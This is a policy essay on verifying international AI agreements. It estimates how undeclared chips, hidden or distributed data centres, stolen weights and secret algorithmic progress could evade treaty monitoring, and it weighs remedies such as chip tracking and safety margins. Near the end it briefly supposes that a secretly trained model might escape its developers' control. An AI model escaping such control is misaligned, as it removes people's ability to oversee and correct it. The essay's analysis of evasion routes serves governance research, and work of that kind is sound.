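| AI in weapons | A visible device with invisible software | Uncertain | Hopeless |
| Improvements after training | A few hours of computing, or none | Uncertain | Hopeless |
| Copied model weights | About a terabyte of data | Uncertain | Hopeless |
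| Better algorithms | A few pages of code | Uncertain | Hopeless |
| What researchers privately know | None | Hopeless | Hopeless |

These ratings are rough judgements. As with declared training runs, a company is easier to catch than a state, which can tell its banks and suppliers to keep quiet.

### Ten thousand undeclared chips

Suppose a state says it has declared all its data centres but leaves out a building with 10,000 H100s. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the building draws 14 megawatts, as an ordinary industrial site might. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips together do about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training run using all of them would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 290.

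Satellites have a fair chance of detecting a data centre building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well different detection methods work as sites get smaller, and cites a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

The difference is probably due to cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers but fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Even so, 3 per cent of a million buildings is 30,000, so analysts would also have to judge whether a tower was unusually big for its building. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of data centres that nobody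 was trying to hide. This building is also close to that limit, since Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw only about 10 megawatts.

Electricity records would show a steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also use power around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. The records could put the building on a list of suspected sites but couldn't show what was inside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of ten ways to check an AI treaty, warned that energy monitoring might catch only large violations.

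Chip sales data are better for estimating large totals than for detecting 10,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred buildings with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

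Smugglers have moved comparable numbers of chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that smuggling has probably seriously damaged American export controls. It cites reports of one order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and of arrests in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. At the same price per chip, the Singapore servers would have held about 7,800 H100s. American exporters must trace the final users of their chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that gaps in enforcement remain.

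That leaves intelligence agencies, which may have intercepted messages, a source among the builders, or better satellites than researchers can use. Nobody outside the agencies can reliably estimate their chances of finding the building. If they had a 20 per cent chance of finding it in a year, they would have a 16 per cent chance in the 290 days before the training run ended. That is below the 20 per cent needed to deter the earlier lie, worth $200 million, when the penalty is $1 billion and the liar keeps its gain.

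A list of suspected sites would help only if inspectors could visit them all. Suppose satellites and power records narrow the search to 300 sites in one country. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 20 challenge inspections per country each year, so inspectors choosing at random would have about a 7 per cent chance of picking the right site that year.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly monitor nearly all AI chips. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates what China could divert through a competent effort starting a year before the deal. The group thought it 80 per cent likely that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power this way without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.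 That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. Even the lower figure is twice the number of chips in this example's building.

A company would find it much harder to hide the same building. The chips would cost $300 million at $30,000 each, and the company would have to hide that spending from its auditors, lenders and insurers as well as from the regulator. The regulator could also ask every electricity company for a list of customers with a steady load above 10 megawatts, then visit those that couldn't explain their usage.

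### A site ten times larger

A site with 100,000 H100s would draw 140 megawatts, and its cooling equipment and power lines would be conspicuous. Scher and colleagues point out that burying the lines would take a long time and that satellites could see the digging. Few other places use this much power, so they are easier to check one by one. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to confirm that it still produces aluminium.

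But the larger site would finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days. At the 20 per cent yearly chance of discovery assumed above, other governments would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding the site in that time. They would need to find it during construction, which usually takes many months. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be hard to conceal, but that nobody could be fully confident that none existed.

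Detection from outside soon becomes impractical below 10,000 chips. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Such sites are too slow for the largest runs, since 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. They matter more under a strict treaty, because 100 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 290 days.

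### Many small sites

A developer can also divide one training run among many sites that exchange results over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading models. Their computing power was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so the gap would close in about five years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI doubted that these projects could gather enough chips for that this decade. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) reported that a model with 72 billion parameters, trained by volunteers over ordinary internet links, performed about as well as some older models of similar size trained in conventional data centres.

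These projects were public, so they show that the method works but not that anyone could keep it secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that small sites can escape heat and electricity monitoring, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. It also concludes that chip registries, combined with whistleblowers and inspections, would make detection possible again.

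MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) is more confident, calling secrecy highly unlikely because a large network could need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could keep such a network secret, but a weaker one for a state, since technicians may not know what they are maintaining, and it took more than 14 years for a senior insider to expose the Soviet germ weapons programme. MIRI also wrote the draft treaty that such a network would defeat, so it has some incentive to be optimistic.

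### Improvements, copies and ideas

Improvements made after training can make an honest declaration out of date. Some, such as better prompts and tools, may need no further training. Others do, but it takes relatively little computing. The draft treaty bans further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, but a declared data centre with 20,000 H100s could do that much in three and a half hours. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the centre's work over 90 days, and compute accounting would probably miss even 2 per cent. An evaluator inside the company might notice that a model had improved, but a rival government would know only if someone told it.

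Copying a model requires no training run, so a state with a stolen model could truthfully declare that it had trained nothing above the limit. The owner still has the original and may not know that a copy exists. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that keeping weights from foreign governments would take unprecedented security. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, though it doesn't say they took a model. The owner might recognise the copy's answers if the thief sold access to it, but would have no answers to examine if the thief used it only in secret.

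Better algorithms weaken every check based on computing power. Rahman uses an estimate that the computing needed to pretrain a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in four years. The building with 10,000 chips could then train it in less than four days, or about 120 chips could train it in 290 days. The estimate dates from 2024, and OpenAI's faster gains in pretraining since early 2026 suggest the current rate may be higher.

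A developer can also keep its algorithm secret. It could declare its FLOP accurately, let inspectors count its chips, and still be a year ahead of what they would infer from those figures.

The hardest thing to check is what researchers know but haven't written down. A team may be fairly sure that a new method would work without having run it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, considers a treaty under which states share research. The receiving state could repeat an experiment to confirm a result, but it might have no way to know whether the other state had done more research in secret.

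The Oxford report suggests two partial remedies. A state might show that a small number of people do all research of a certain kind in particular buildings, and that everything they produce goes to the state's partners. It could also open several kinds of records, which would be hard to fake consistently. Neither remedy would reveal an idea that a researcher had kept private. States don't reliably share even knowledge that others badly need. Harack and colleagues note that governments have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies, despite international rules that require it.

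### Why are weapons harder to check than data centres?

Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their plan, much like the designs described earlier, combines hashes with a shared computing site. It also requires both sides to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

They rate agreements on AI-enabled weapons much lower, with "very limited" verification today and "limited" verification after five years. Part of the problem is technical, because the plan for data centres depends on equipment that inspectors can watch all the time, and these devices are mobile. The political obstacle is probably greater. To prove that a weapon follows a rule, a state may have to reveal how it works, which could help an enemy defeat it. Governments might accept this risk for a commercial data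 centre but not for a missile.

AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval before firing. The inspector could read its software if the owner allowed it, but the owner could install a different version later that day. Unarmed mobile devices used by a spy agency or an army raise the same difficulty.

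Harack and colleagues see even less hope for agreements on cyberweapons, which states can develop and stockpile in secret. After an attack, the victim often can't tell who was responsible.

### What could replace detection?

Larger penalties can't make up for a tiny chance of detection. If a state or developer gains $200 million from a false report, keeps the money even if caught, and has a one in 1,000 chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion to deter it. Governments would do better to make hidden cheating harder or less useful.

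Inspectors could start by recording each advanced chip when it leaves the production line and following it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for advanced chips are infeasible today, and under the regime they describe, any factory where inspectors couldn't track chips this way would have to stop production.

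The main objection to tracking chips is that it comes too late for those already sold. If a million of them are missing, even a perfect register of new chips won't show where they are. The missing chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but until they wear out, better algorithms will make it possible to train increasingly capable models on them.

A treaty could also treat unexplained gaps as violations. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a state guilty if it refused to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. If the same rule covered missing chips, a state that had bought a million chips but could show inspectors only 990,000 would have to explain the difference or face the penalty, even if inspectors never found the other 10,000.

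But honest states lose track of chips too, because chips break, owners resell them, and clerks make mistakes. An error rate of 1 per cent in the records of a million chips would also leave 10,000 unexplained, so a rule strict enough to catch the hidden building would punish honest states with ordinary bookkeeping. Iraq's experience with inspectors suggests that assuming the worst can be dangerous. A milder rule would count missing chips as if they were running all the time and deduct their work from the state's allowance. This would work for a limit on total computing, but a state that wanted one forbidden model might willingly accept the deduction.

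Some proposals accept that a little cheating will go undetected, so they set the limit well below the level thought to be dangerous. Suppose negotiators believe that AI becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP and ban all training runs above 10²⁵. A run in a hidden building that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 290 days would break the rule but use only a tenth of the compute they consider dangerous.

Plan A relies on a different margin, the monitored projects' lead in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped to write the plan, says that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It says a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the monitored projects would have about 66 times as much computing power. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan for the careers organisation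 80,000 Hours, repeat the group's claim that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The margin also protects only against falling behind a rival, for instance in a war, where it matters that everyone else has far more chips. On today's numbers, 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. However capable the monitored models are, a model trained secretly on those chips might still help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developers' control.

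Algorithmic progress is the strongest objection to relying on a margin. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years, after which negotiators would have to lower the limit and look for smaller sites. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no deal between countries that distrust each other will work. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress by restricting research on algorithms, but secret research is among the hardest things for inspectors to detect.

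Finally, states could limit their agreements to promises they can check. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool money, chips or staff for a shared project, because the members would run it together. States could also verify transfers of chips or of knowledge about AI risks, if the sender could tolerate possible misuse. Limiting the number of chips at known data centres would be a modest next step.

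Agreements that limit only what is easy to count may leave the most dangerous activities unrestricted, and may even encourage them. In 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships, which were easy to count, and then competed to build heavy cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. They did not agree to limit those until 1930. A treaty that counted only the chips in large data centres could similarly push states towards smaller sites and secret work on algorithms.
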